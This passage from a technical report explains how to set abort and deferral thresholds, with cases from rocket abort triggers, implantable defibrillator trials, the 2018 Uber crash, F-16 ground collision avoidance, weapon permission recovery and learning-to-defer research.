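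Their alternative sets a threshold for each group and for the larger groups that contain it, and divides the permitted error probability among them. The method applies the threshold of the smallest group that has a valid one, and tries a larger group if the question's score is too low for that threshold. (They call the high-probability version of the overall bound "conformal risk control" too, although Xu and colleagues use the name for the average guarantee.) On one set of science questions, two of the three models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials. As Salem and colleagues point out, that result is still compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.6%, by the same arithmetic as the table of error-free actions.

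This protection reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points compared with a single threshold, and on a harder set of questions some models abstained every time. The statistical guarantee is also weaker than it appears, because the method tests 100 thresholds in each group and keeps the loosest that passes, but corrects for the number of groups and not for the number of thresholds. Testing from the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure would fix this.

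Small groups are the main obstacle. If the drone's 8,500 landings were spread evenly over 50 neighbourhoods, each would have 170. Even with no wrongful landings in a neighbourhood, the upper bound on its wrongful-landing rate would be 1.7%, or 4.0% after a correction for 50 groups, so the operator could not show that any neighbourhood met a 0.75% cap. The operator would do better to use a few large groups in which a wrongful landing does similar harm, such as one for farmland and another for the areas around schools.

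### Setting a limit for events too rare to sample

The sample-size problem is extreme for engineers who design abort systems for crewed rockets, because they want false aborts to be extremely rare but have few or no flights to learn from. Hanson, Hill and Beard, in *Launch Vehicle Abort Analysis for Failures Leading to Loss of Control*, describe how a NASA team handled this for Ares I, a rocket that was meant to carry astronauts in the Orion capsule but was cancelled in 2010. If the rocket began to lose control, its computers would recommend an abort, and early in the flight an escape rocket would pull the capsule away. Fussell and Rahaman (2018), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explain that computers start such aborts automatically because people would often react too slowly.

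The Ares I abort system monitored quantities such as how fast the rocket was turning and how far it pointed from its intended direction. High readings were a sign of failure, so the rocket would abort if a reading rose above its threshold. The team simulated thousands of flights without failures, varying the winds, the engines and other conditions, and set each threshold above the readings from those flights. They aimed for a false-abort probability of about one in a million.

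They first assumed that the readings followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and set each trigger a fixed number of standard deviations above the average. When they ran new sets of 2,000 simulated flights, changing only the random numbers, some healthy flights crossed the triggers. If the false-abort rate were really one in a million, a set of 2,000 flights would have only about a 0.2% chance of containing a false abort. Most of the readings also failed a standard test for a Gaussian distribution. One flight reached a value that a Gaussian would produce about once in a billion flights.

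The average and standard deviation describe the bulk of the readings, but a false abort depends on the few highest. The team therefore fitted a curve to the tail alone, using a method from extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate rare floods. They took the top 5% of readings at each altitude, or 100 out of 2,000, and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those readings exceeded a cut-off μ. If ζ is the share of readings above the cut-off, here 0.05, then for any higher value x

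P(reading > x) = ζ × [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how far the tail stretches, and the shape ξ sets how heavy it is. To find the trigger x* that a healthy flight crosses with probability p*, set the left side to p* and solve for x:

x* = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/p*)^ξ − 1]

One or two outliers could change the fitted shape a great deal, which put sharp spikes in the trigger from one altitude to the next. The team therefore set ξ to zero. The tail then falls off exponentially, and the formula becomes

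x* = μ + σ × ln(ζ/p*)

This gave a slightly worse fit to individual points in exchange for a much steadier trigger.

Hanson and colleagues' printed formula omits ζ, even though their curve describes only the readings above the cut-off. When ξ is zero, this omission raises the trigger by σ × ln 20, or about 3σ. If the team used the printed formula, its triggers were about one-twentieth as likely to cause a false abort as intended, but would have detected real failures later.

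### Correcting for a whole flight and adding margins

A trigger with a one-in-a-million chance of a false abort at each altitude would have a much higher chance over a whole flight. Readings at neighbouring altitudes are closely related, though, so the team didn't have to treat every altitude as a separate chance. They estimated the distance over which the readings stayed correlated, taking the point where the correlation fell below a value such as 0.5, and used

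p* ≈ (probability for the whole flight) × (correlation distance / total range)

With a correlation distance of 2,000 feet and a range of 200,000 feet, the flight contains about 100 separate chances, so a target of one in a million for the flight becomes one in 100 million at each altitude. This is the Bonferroni correction again, applied to stretches of altitude instead of thresholds.

Suppose 5% of healthy flights at some altitude turn faster than 1.0 degree per second, and σ is 0.1. A probability of one in a million gives a trigger of 2.08 degrees per second, and the corrected probability gives 2.54. Without ζ, the formula would give 2.84 for the corrected probability.

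Even the corrected triggers were too low in places. At some altitudes the fitted trigger was below the highest simulated reading, because a single outlier was far above a tight cluster. Higher up, healthy flights turned so slowly that a trigger just above their readings would have caused an abort over a harmless movement. The team therefore required a minimum gap between the trigger and the highest simulated reading. They also kept the trigger high for some distance on either side of each peak, in case the peak came slightly earlier or later in a real flight, and added an allowance for severe wind gusts, calculated from separate simulations.

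The first two adjustments rested on engineering judgement, so the final triggers don't correspond to a known false-abort probability, and one in a million is better read as a starting point. The fit also had to extend from 2,000 simulated flights to events expected once in 100 million, with no data to confirm that the tail kept the same shape that far out. Hanson and colleagues also justify the margins by noting that the simulation might misrepresent the rocket. More simulated flights wouldn't correct that, so they recommend checking the models in test flights before relying on the triggers.

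### False aborts against late aborts

In most of the earlier examples, a looser rule lets more wrongful actions through. For Ares I, where the wrongful action would be to keep flying a failing rocket, a looser trigger mainly delayed the abort. A rocket that is losing control turns faster and faster, so its readings eventually cross even a high trigger. By then the structure may have begun to break up, or the capsule may be unable to get away safely. Hanson and colleagues express the trade-off roughly as

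crew losses ≈ (real failures) × (1 − E) + (false aborts) × (1 − E)

where E is the share of aborts that the crew survives. A higher trigger reduces false aborts but lowers E in real failures. Aborts that never happen at all are much rarer, because the sensors are duplicated and reliable, and because a failure of the navigation sensors would itself send the rocket out of control.

Suppose one flight in 500 needs an abort, and crews survive 90% of aborts. Real failures would then kill the crew on 200 flights per million. If a higher trigger threshold lowered survival in those failures to 89%, crews would die on 20 more. False aborts at the target rate of one per million flights would add only 0.1 fatal flights per million, and a hundred times as many false aborts would add 10. If crew safety were all that mattered, a team with these figures should accept many more false aborts to gain one percentage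 point of survival, but the main harm from a false abort is the loss of the mission.

The team measured lateness with a second set of simulations, in which a part such as an engine actuator failed at a random moment. After a reading crossed its trigger, the simulation added the time needed to confirm the problem, command the abort and build up thrust in the escape rocket. It then checked whether the launch rocket had passed a structural or other limit before the capsule left.

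These tests showed how to detect failures sooner without adding false aborts. Combining the pitch and yaw readings into one number detected diagonal movements earlier than separate triggers did. Using the readings before the flight-control software smoothed them also sped up detection. These raw readings had higher peaks and so needed a higher trigger, but they responded fast enough to reach it sooner anyway. Roll needed only a loose trigger, because the rocket could roll considerably and still reach orbit.

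### Aborts caused by failed sensors

The tail method covers healthy rockets whose sensors work. A broken sensor can also cause a false abort. In *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, Melcher, Cruz and colleagues (2015) estimate that risk for the Space Launch System, NASA's next large crewed rocket. They use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it.

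Their example is a trigger for low tank pressure. Four sensors each normally read 40 pounds per square inch, three flight computers average the readings, and the rocket aborts if the average falls below 25. If one sensor fails to zero, the average is 30 and the rocket does not abort, but a second such failure lowers the average to 20 and triggers an abort. Averaging also makes it easier to miss a real leak. If the true pressure is 20 and one sensor sticks at its maximum of 60, the average is 30 and the rocket does not abort. Using a middle value instead of the average would prevent this miss.

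Melcher and colleagues multiply each component's failure rate by the flight time of ten minutes. Some failures produce a reading between zero and the maximum, and predicting their effect would take many simulations. The researchers instead assume that every such failure causes a false abort when they estimate false aborts, and that it hides a real problem when they estimate missed aborts. The totals are therefore upper limits, so if they meet the requirement, no more detailed analysis is necessary.

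The upper limit for a false abort was 5.7 in ten million flights. Nearly all of it came from common-cause failures, in which one problem, such as vibration or a design fault, disables several duplicate parts together. Common-cause failures of the flight computers' hardware made up about three-quarters of the total. Each sensor had about a 7-in-a-million chance of failing to zero, so two would fail independently only about three times in ten billion flights, and a fifth or sixth sensor would hardly have lowered the total.

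Software that discards suspect readings reduced the total by 10.7%. It removed some of the risk from bad sensor data but added some risk because the software itself can fail. Melcher and colleagues used partly fictitious failure rates to protect sensitive data, so the results illustrate the method but provide little information about the actual rocket. Common-cause failures matter more generally, because duplicate parts protect against independent failures but can all share the same weakness.

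### What the Space Launch System team did

Every trigger adds some risk of a false abort, so engineers also have to decide which triggers to include. *Application of Fault Management Theory* (Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson, 2014) describes how the Space Launch System team compared them. For each way the mission could fail, the team estimated which trigger would detect the failure first, how much warning it would give, and how likely the crew would be to survive with that much warning. Adding these results across failures gives the probability per mission that a trigger saves the crew. The team weighed this against the missions that the trigger's false alarms would end and the small number of crews that would die in unnecessary aborts.

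Ideally, engineers would add the most valuable trigger first, recalculate the value of the rest, and stop when the next one would save only slightly more crews than it would lose missions. Recalculation matters because two triggers may detect the same failures, which makes the second nearly worthless. The team didn't follow this procedure in full because it lacked the time and a suitable tool. The team did generally require two measurements to agree before an abort, and each computer waited until the reading had stayed beyond the trigger's threshold for a set period.

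Lo and colleagues report that the team didn't favour crew safety so strongly that false aborts became likely. Astronauts had accepted high risks, and an unnecessary abort could waste a flight costing up to a billion dollars and endanger the programme. Lo and colleagues say the right balance is still debated.

Klotz reports in *NASA Mulls Next Step After SLS Hot-Fire Abort* that engineers deliberately set conservative limits for a ground test of the rocket's engines in January 2021 to protect hardware that was due to fly. The limits cut the test short. A stricter rule made sense here than in flight, because stopping a rocket that is bolted to a test stand puts no crew at risk and the engineers can run the test again.

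Anzalone (2018), in *Optimization of Second Fault Detection Thresholds to Maximize Mission Probability of Success*, fitted fault-detection limits for the rocket's navigation unit. The unit can detect one faulty gyroscope and continue without it. After a second gyroscope fault, the unit can no longer be trusted, and detecting that fault may lead to an abort. But many second faults are too small to keep the rocket from reaching its intended orbit. Anzalone searched for looser limits that would ignore these harmless faults, then tested them in about 4,000 new simulated flights, each with a second gyroscope fault of random size.

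| Gyroscope limits | Flights that reached the right orbit | Of these, faults detected needlessly | Harmful faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,554 | 2,371 | 0 |
| One looser set for the whole flight | 2,529 | 726 | 354 |
| Looser limits that vary during the flight | 2,564 | 634 | 216 |

The varying limits produced 1,737 fewer needless detections than the original limits but 216 more missed faults, a ratio of about eight to one. The change is worthwhile only if a missed fault is less than about eight times as bad as a needless abort. Anzalone's search gave the two errors equal weight, partly because the rocket's upper stage might still complete the mission after a missed fault. This weighting is a judgement about how bad each error is, and it deserves as much scrutiny as the simulations.

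The team adopted looser limits for the gyroscopes but kept the original ones for the accelerometers, where new limits brought no clear gain. Anzalone first optimised the limits for each period of the flight separately. Some limits then became tighter as the flight went on, and the unit suddenly reported small faults that had been within the limits minutes earlier, so Anzalone had to optimise all the periods together.

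## Decisions that unfold over time

A drone in flight computes a new confidence score many times a second, and every score is another chance to abort by mistake. Suppose the delivery drone checks 10 images a second for obstacles ahead and brakes to a hover whenever an image scores below the threshold. An hour of flight contains 36,000 images, so even if only 1% of the images of clear air score too low, the drone will brake for nothing about 360 times an hour, which can make it almost unusable.

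### Requiring several low scores in a row

The usual remedy is a persistence rule, which makes the system react only when the alarm lasts. For example, the drone might brake only after three low scores in a row. If errors in different images are independent, the chance that any three images are all wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million. The drone then brakes needlessly about 0.04 times an hour, or once in 28 hours of flight, but it reacts to a real obstacle 0.2 seconds later because it waits for two more images.

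The wait is longer if the detector sometimes misses the obstacle, because each miss restarts the count. If the detector catches a real obstacle in 70% of images, the first low score arrives after 1.4 images on average, but three in a row take 6.4 images, about half a second longer. Braking on any three low scores out of the last five avoids some of these restarts but causes about 0.2 false aborts an hour.

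Errors in consecutive images are rarely independent, though. If sunlight on a wet roof looks like an obstacle in one image, it will probably look like one a tenth of a second later. Suppose that 1% of images are still wrong, but each error has a 90% chance of continuing into the next image. The errors then come in runs that average 10 images, with 36 runs an hour, and 81% of the runs last for at least three images. The three-in-a-row rule now produces 29 false aborts an hour, about 800 times as many as in the first calculation. Reducing the rate to 0.04 an hour again would require 66 low scores in a row and a delay of 6.5 seconds.

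An engineer should therefore measure how long false alarms last before choosing the count. If they last seconds, a second type of sensor will probably help more than a longer wait, since a radar is unlikely to register the same reflection as an obstacle.

### Wald's sequential test

A persistence rule also wastes evidence. One good score after two very low ones resets the count to zero, and the low scores no longer affect the decision. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that keeps all the evidence and stops as soon as there is enough to decide.

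Suppose the drone hovers over a landing site and has to decide whether the site is clear. After each image, the software computes a likelihood ratio:

L = P(all readings so far, if the site is clear) / P(all readings so far, if the site is obstructed)

Let α be the acceptable chance of landing at an obstructed site and β the acceptable chance of turning away from a clear one. Wald's test has two boundaries:

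- land when L ≥ (1 − β)/α
- abort when L ≤ β/(1 − α)
- otherwise, take another image

If both error rates are allowed to be 1%, the boundaries are 99 and 1/99. Suppose each image reads "clear" at 80% of clear sites and 20% of obstructed ones. Every "clear" reading then multiplies L by 4, and every "obstructed" reading divides it by 4. A lead of three "clear" readings gives 64, which is below 99, and a lead of four gives 256. The drone therefore lands when "clear" readings outnumber "obstructed" ones by four, and aborts when "obstructed" readings outnumber "clear" ones by four.

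If the readings are independent, this test takes 6.6 images on average and gives the wrong answer 0.4% of the time. A majority vote over a fixed number of images would need 15 to do about as well. The test needs fewer because at easy sites it stops after four matching readings, which take under half a second. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer independent observations on average.

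Repeated errors undermine this test too, because it counts four images of the same reflection as four separate pieces of evidence. The test also has no fixed end, and at a confusing site the readings can go back and forth until the battery runs low. Designers therefore add a time limit and a fallback for when it expires.

### When another look is worth its cost

Wald's test treats every error rate as given. A designer who knows the loss from each outcome can work out directly whether more evidence is worth collecting. In the earlier drone example, a wrongful landing has a loss of 200 and an abort has a loss of 5. Suppose that flying a few metres sideways for another look adds a loss of 0.5, and that this second look gives a "clear" reading at 90% of clear sites and 20% of obstructed ones.

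At a score of 0.96, landing has an expected loss of 8 and aborting has a loss of 5, so the drone should abort if it can't look again. If it does look again, it gets a "clear" reading 87% of the time. That reading lowers the chance of an obstruction from 4% to 0.9%, low enough to land. The average loss with a second look is 2.74, including the look itself and the aborts that follow a bad reading, compared with 5 for aborting immediately.

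Repeating the calculation for other scores gives a rule with three responses.

| Score | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Above 0.994 | Land at once |
| 0.908 to 0.994 | Look again, then land if the reading is "clear" |
| Below 0.908 | Abort at once |

Above the band, an obstruction is so unlikely that another look isn't worth taking. Below it, even a "clear" reading would leave too much doubt to land. With a single threshold of 0.975, the drone would have turned back from many sites that it could have confirmed were clear in a few more seconds.

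The band narrows as the drawbacks of looking again increase, for example when the battery is low. The band also depends on whether the new view would add information, because another image from the same spot, through the same fog, would probably repeat the earlier mistake.

### Defibrillators that wait longer

Medicine has the best evidence on the effects of waiting, because researchers have randomly assigned patients to devices that wait different lengths of time before treating. An implanted defibrillator can treat a dangerously fast heart rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless, or with a shock. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) describes how the device decides whether to treat.

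An implantable defibrillator first checks whether the heart rate has stayed above a programmed rate for a programmed time. It may then check the shape and regularity of the heartbeat to rule out fast rhythms that begin in the upper chambers and seldom need a shock. In this report's terms, the heart rate is the score, the programmed time is a persistence rule, and an unneeded treatment is a wrongful action.

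Doctors long assumed that an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) should react quickly. In 2012 Moss, Schuger and colleagues published MADIT-RIT, a trial that tested this assumption by randomly assigning 1,500 patients at high risk of cardiac arrest to one of three device settings. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) describes the settings in full.

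| Setting | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Delay before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170 to 199 | 2.5 seconds |
| | 200 or more | 1 second |
| High-rate | 200 or more | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 170 to 199 | 60 seconds |
| | 200 to 249 | 12 seconds |
| | 250 or more | 2.5 seconds |

The high-rate setting mainly raised the threshold, leaving rates of 170 to 199 untreated. The delayed setting kept the old threshold but required the fast rhythm to last longer. The results below are hazard ratios, which compare the rate of events under each setting with that under the conventional setting, so a ratio of 0.5 means events occurred at half the rate. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

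| Outcome | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| First inappropriate treatment | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Death from any cause | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |
| First fainting episode | 1.32 (0.71–2.47) | 1.09 (0.58–2.05) |

Both settings cut inappropriate treatment by more than three-quarters. The fall in deaths was statistically significant for the high-rate setting and just short of significant for the delayed one. Fainting, the most obvious danger of waiting, did not increase significantly, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a doubling.

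### Why waiting helped

Many fast rhythms stop by themselves. A defibrillator needs a few seconds to charge before it can deliver a shock, and *State of the art of ICD programming* reports that 34% of the fast episodes in the shock group of an earlier trial, *PainFREE Rx II*, ended while the device was charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. In *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026) summarise a later analysis of MADIT-RIT, in which many arrhythmias also ended on their own when the delay was longer, and the device still treated those that persisted.

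Waiting therefore also reduced the number of treatments that an independent panel judged appropriate in MADIT-RIT. Appropriate pacing fell from 111 cases under the conventional setting to 38 under the high-rate setting and 20 under the delayed one, without a rise in deaths. The panel could tell whether a rhythm was of the dangerous type but not whether it would have stopped ten seconds later. Engineers who label test cases for an abort rule face the same problem whenever a hazard can clear without action.

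It is less clear why fewer patients died. Fleeman and Aleong report that patients who receive shocks die sooner, but that one study found no such link for shocks caused by a broken lead. This suggests that shocks may be a sign of a failing heart and not a cause of death. But that can't explain a difference in deaths between randomly assigned groups, whose hearts should have been equally ill on average. The treatments themselves may do some harm, and the American College of Cardiology's review suggests that pacing in particular may be responsible, because it fell much more than shocks did. Chance may also have exaggerated the benefit.

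Later results support that more cautious reading. The ADVANCE III trial assigned 1,902 patients to one of two device settings, which reacted when either 18 of the last 24 heartbeats or 30 of the last 40 were fast. At the slowest rate that counted as fast, about 188 beats per minute, 18 beats take just under six seconds and 30 take nearly ten. NEJM's *Longer Detection Time Helps Prevent Unnecessary ICD Shocks* (2013) reports that the longer count reduced treatments from 557 to 346. But the death rates were similar, at 5.5 and 6.3 per 100 patient-years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014).

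The meta-analysis *Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* (2014) pooled six studies with 7,687 patients. Settings that reduced treatment were associated with 30% fewer deaths across all six studies and 26% fewer in the four randomised trials, with no significant difference in fainting. MADIT-RIT was one of those four trials, so the pooled figures do not independently confirm its result.

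Devices can also try a milder action before a drastic one. In the APPRAISE ATP trial, all the devices used modern settings that wait longer before treating, and some also tried one burst of pacing before a shock. Schuger, Joung and colleagues report in *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients* that the pacing delayed the first shock (hazard ratio 0.72), although the total number of shocks did not differ significantly. Schuger told Healio (2024) that the absolute reduction in risk was about 1% a year.

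A wearable defibrillator, which patients use for a few months while doctors decide whether they need an implant, can get further evidence from the patient. It sounds a warning before a shock, and a conscious patient can press a button to stop it. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry in which 22 of 781 patients stopped 47 shocks this way. In 24 of the 47 episodes, the patient had a sustained ventricular tachycardia, a potentially dangerous rhythm, but was well enough to press the button. A patient's ability to respond is easy to check and is highly relevant evidence that an immediate shock isn't needed.

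### What the longer wait can miss

An implanted defibrillator that waits for a fast rhythm to persist may never treat a fatal rhythm that it measures as slow or intermittent. *Failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias* (2017) reviewed ten patients at four institutions whose defibrillators worked normally but failed to promptly treat ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Five died, four needed shocks from an external machine, and a late shock from the implant saved one. In nine cases the rhythm never met the programmed criteria. Seven of those nine devices used rate settings that agreed with general recommendations but that no published trial had tested on the same manufacturer's devices.

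Such failures are easy to overlook. Monkhouse and colleagues explain in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* that hospitals rarely examine a defibrillator after its owner dies. Their London clinic found no missed arrhythmias among 849 patients in a 2020 review and went on using similar settings for more than 4,000 patients. It later identified six patients who had died without receiving the shocks they needed, but only through incidental downloads from their devices.

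These cases show that longer waits and higher rate thresholds can kill, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar deaths went unexamined. The randomised trials are a better guide to the overall balance because they count every death, whether or not anyone identified its cause. Deaths did not rise in those trials, though the results are most reliable for the devices and settings they tested.

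Clinics have been slow to adopt the longer waits. In *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, Saleh, Arnold and colleagues found that 68.7% of 1,815 European devices implanted between 2018 and 2022 did not meet the standard for restricting treatment.

### The second that Uber's test car waited

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when the car's software detected an emergency, it delayed any planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the person in the driver's seat took over. Uber had added this delay, called "action suppression," because it feared that the unfinished system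 would brake violently for hazards that did not exist.

If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software checked whether braking within set limits, at most 7 metres per second squared, could still prevent the collision. The car braked if it could, and otherwise sounded a warning and slowed gently. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and so treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It did not place her partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. The NTSB's final report records that at 1.2 seconds the software determined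 that a collision was imminent and that braking within its limits could no longer prevent it. The one-second delay then left about 0.2 seconds. The person in the driver's seat, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A delay that suits a defibrillator was so dangerous here because a car must start braking well before impact. At 44 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop, and without braking it covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. Even if its brakes act instantly, it must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before the expected impact, so with a one-second delay it must recognise the danger at least 2.4 seconds before. The delay filters out false alarms at little risk when hazards are recognised earlier than that, but when they are recognised later it uses up the time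 in which braking could have worked.

By the time the delay began, the car could no longer have stopped within its limits, so removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision, but it could have made it less severe. Assuming again that the brakes act instantly, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 mph. The same braking in the 0.2 seconds left after the delay could have reduced the speed by only about 3 mph.

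The software lost more time earlier, by discarding the object's previous positions whenever the object's label changed. To decide whether to slow down, it had to determine whether something was moving towards its lane, and those positions were relevant whatever the object was. A sequential test for movement towards the lane would have kept accumulating evidence through every change of label. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later revised the software and told investigators that the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

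### Waiting until the last safe moment

Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that took control at every sign of danger would constantly interrupt them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16s in 2014, avoids this by intervening very late. It is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness, become disoriented or failed to notice the ground.

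The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. It does nothing while the predicted path clears the ground by a set margin. When that margin is about to disappear, it takes over, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. An attentive pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the lack of a pull-up is strong evidence that something is wrong. The designers put avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot ahead of preventing collisions, because pilots switch off a system that annoys them, which leaves them unprotected.

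Auto GCAS delays drastic manoeuvres to avoid false alarms, as Uber's software did. Auto GCAS calculates the delay from the time its fallback needs, so the wait ends just before the commit point, whereas Uber's delay was one second however close the hazard was. Auto GCAS also acts with full force after the wait.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots by the early 2020s. In a 2016 case whose cockpit video the Air Force released, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. These cases are persuasive because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died. However, a count of saves doesn't measure the false-abort rate. The method also depends on an accurate map and a predictable manoeuvre, whereas a car has to predict the paths of pedestrians, which is much harder than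 predicting the position of a mountain.

### Getting permission back

After an abort, the system needs a rule for when it may act again. Suppose the delivery drone descends at scores of 0.975 or more and holds below that. If the score wavers between 0.97 and 0.98, the drone will start and stop its descent several times a second. Hysteresis prevents this by requiring a higher score to resume than to continue. For example, the drone might stop at any score below 0.975 but resume only at 0.99 or above. A designer can also require the score to stay high for a set time before the drone resumes. Both methods cause some false aborts, because the drone will sometimes keep holding over a site that is already safe.

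For weapons, an enemy may cause the fluctuations deliberately. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a recovery rule for autonomous weapons in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Oktenli's example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Jamming cuts its data link and disrupts its navigation, so the weapon correctly loses permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns or the target track steadies for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it restores full permission at once, and an enemy who can switch the jamming on and off has some control over when the weapon may fire.

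Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose permission immediately but regain it slowly. To regain it, the weapon would need sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these. Permission would also stay tied to the evidence used to grant it, so it would lapse if the target track or the software version changed before the attack. Testers would jam the weapon in pulses and plot its permissions over time to see whether any came back too early. Oktenli doesn't propose one recovery time for every weapon, since a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition flying near civilians.

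Removing a weapon's permission immediately works only if the signal that triggers the removal is reliable. Suppose a weapon checks its evidence 10 times a second, 1% of checks fail by mistake, independently of one another, and the weapon needs 30 seconds of unbroken good checks to regain permission. Even with no enemy present, it would have permission only about 5% of the time, because the chance that the last 300 checks were all good is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If it took three failures in a row to remove permission or restart the clock, the weapon would have permission more than 99.9% of the time, and a real failure would remove permission only 0.2 seconds later. Immediate removal therefore suits clear-cut failures, such as a dead data link, better than a noisy confidence score.

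Oktenli also considers the objection that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously to create a sanctuary where the weapon can't attack. Oktenli replies that the enemy will jam anyway, and that leaving a weapon with full permission when its evidence is poor lets it attack on bad information without defeating the jamming. Oktenli would have designers decide beforehand what a jammed weapon may still do. It could keep navigating, tracking the target, relaying data or returning to a set area, and it might still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

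This reduces the harm the sanctuary does but doesn't eliminate it, because any target that requires the missing evidence stays safe while the jamming lasts. Slow recovery can even make the sanctuary easier to maintain. With a 30-second recovery time, an enemy needs only one effective pulse every 29 seconds to keep the weapon from attacking, and Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. The rule makes it harder for an enemy to trick the weapon into a wrongful attack but easier to cause false aborts. That is probably a good trade near civilians, but it could be disastrous for a ship's last defence against incoming missiles.

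## Handing the decision to a person

Referring doubtful landing sites to a remote operator helps a drone only if the operator judges those sites better than the drone does and answers in time. If the battery will last 90 seconds and an answer takes two minutes, the drone needs another fallback.

An operator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on the sites the software hands over, because sites that confuse the software often confuse people too. If the software is confident about 900 of 1,000 sites and doubtful about the other 100, the relevant figure is the operator's accuracy on those 100.

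| Who decides | Right on confident sites | Right on doubtful sites | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 99% | 70% | 39 |
| Operator alone | 98% | 75% | 43 |
| Software, with doubtful sites referred | 99% | 75% | 34 |

The operator judges 95.7% of all sites correctly. A company that expected the same accuracy on the doubtful sites would predict about 13 errors from the combined system, but it would get 34. It takes 20 referrals to prevent one error. If phoning the customer let the operator judge 95% of the doubtful sites correctly, the total would fall to 14 errors. Giving the person new information can therefore help much more than asking for a second opinion on the same picture.

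### Learning to defer

Chow's rule compares the machine's chance of being right with a threshold set by costs. In research on "learning to defer", the rule also depends on the person's chance of being right about the same case. If all errors are equally bad and asking costs nothing, the best rule, as set out by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, is to defer when

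P(person is right about this case) ≥ P(machine is right about this case)

A machine should hand a case to a person when the person is more likely to get it right. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 doesn't account for the person's accuracy, so the machine would hand over a case where it is 60% sure and the person would be right only half the time, and keep one where it is 95% sure and the person would be right 99% of the time.

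Asking usually does cost something, and *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) adds a penalty for it to the cost of the person's errors. If W is the cost of a wrongful action and A is the cost of asking, the machine should defer when

P(person is right) − P(machine is right) > A/W

With W at 200 and A at 5, the person's chance of being right has to be more than 2.5 percentage points higher. The drone's operator is five points better on doubtful sites, so the operator meets this condition. If the person never makes mistakes, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

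Designers seldom know these probabilities, so the system has to learn them from cases that record both the right answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a training method that gives the classifier an extra output, "defer", alongside its possible answers. Each training case raises the output for the right answer, and also raises "defer" if the person answered correctly. After training, the system defers whenever "defer" is the highest output.

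A person's accuracy can also change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore built a deferral rule that accounts for the time and the person's recent results. They tested it on photographs, using simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of real annotators. In the simulation of one annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply late in the session, the rule raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. Replaying that annotator's real answers gave a similar gain.

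Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 percentage points, though feedback mattered more when the person didn't follow that pattern. The team also tested the rule on chest X-rays, but with a simulated radiologist whose fatigue they had deliberately exaggerated, so the size of that gain is weak evidence of how much the rule would help in a real hospital.

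If a system stops referring cases to a tired person, it gets no new results from that person and can't tell when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest referring a case occasionally to check. Referrals can also cause fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models this by adding one to the person's workload after every referral and letting accuracy depend on the running total. Under such a model, referring an easy case in the morning can make the person more likely to get a hard case wrong in the afternoon.

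### Mammograms that AI passes to radiologists

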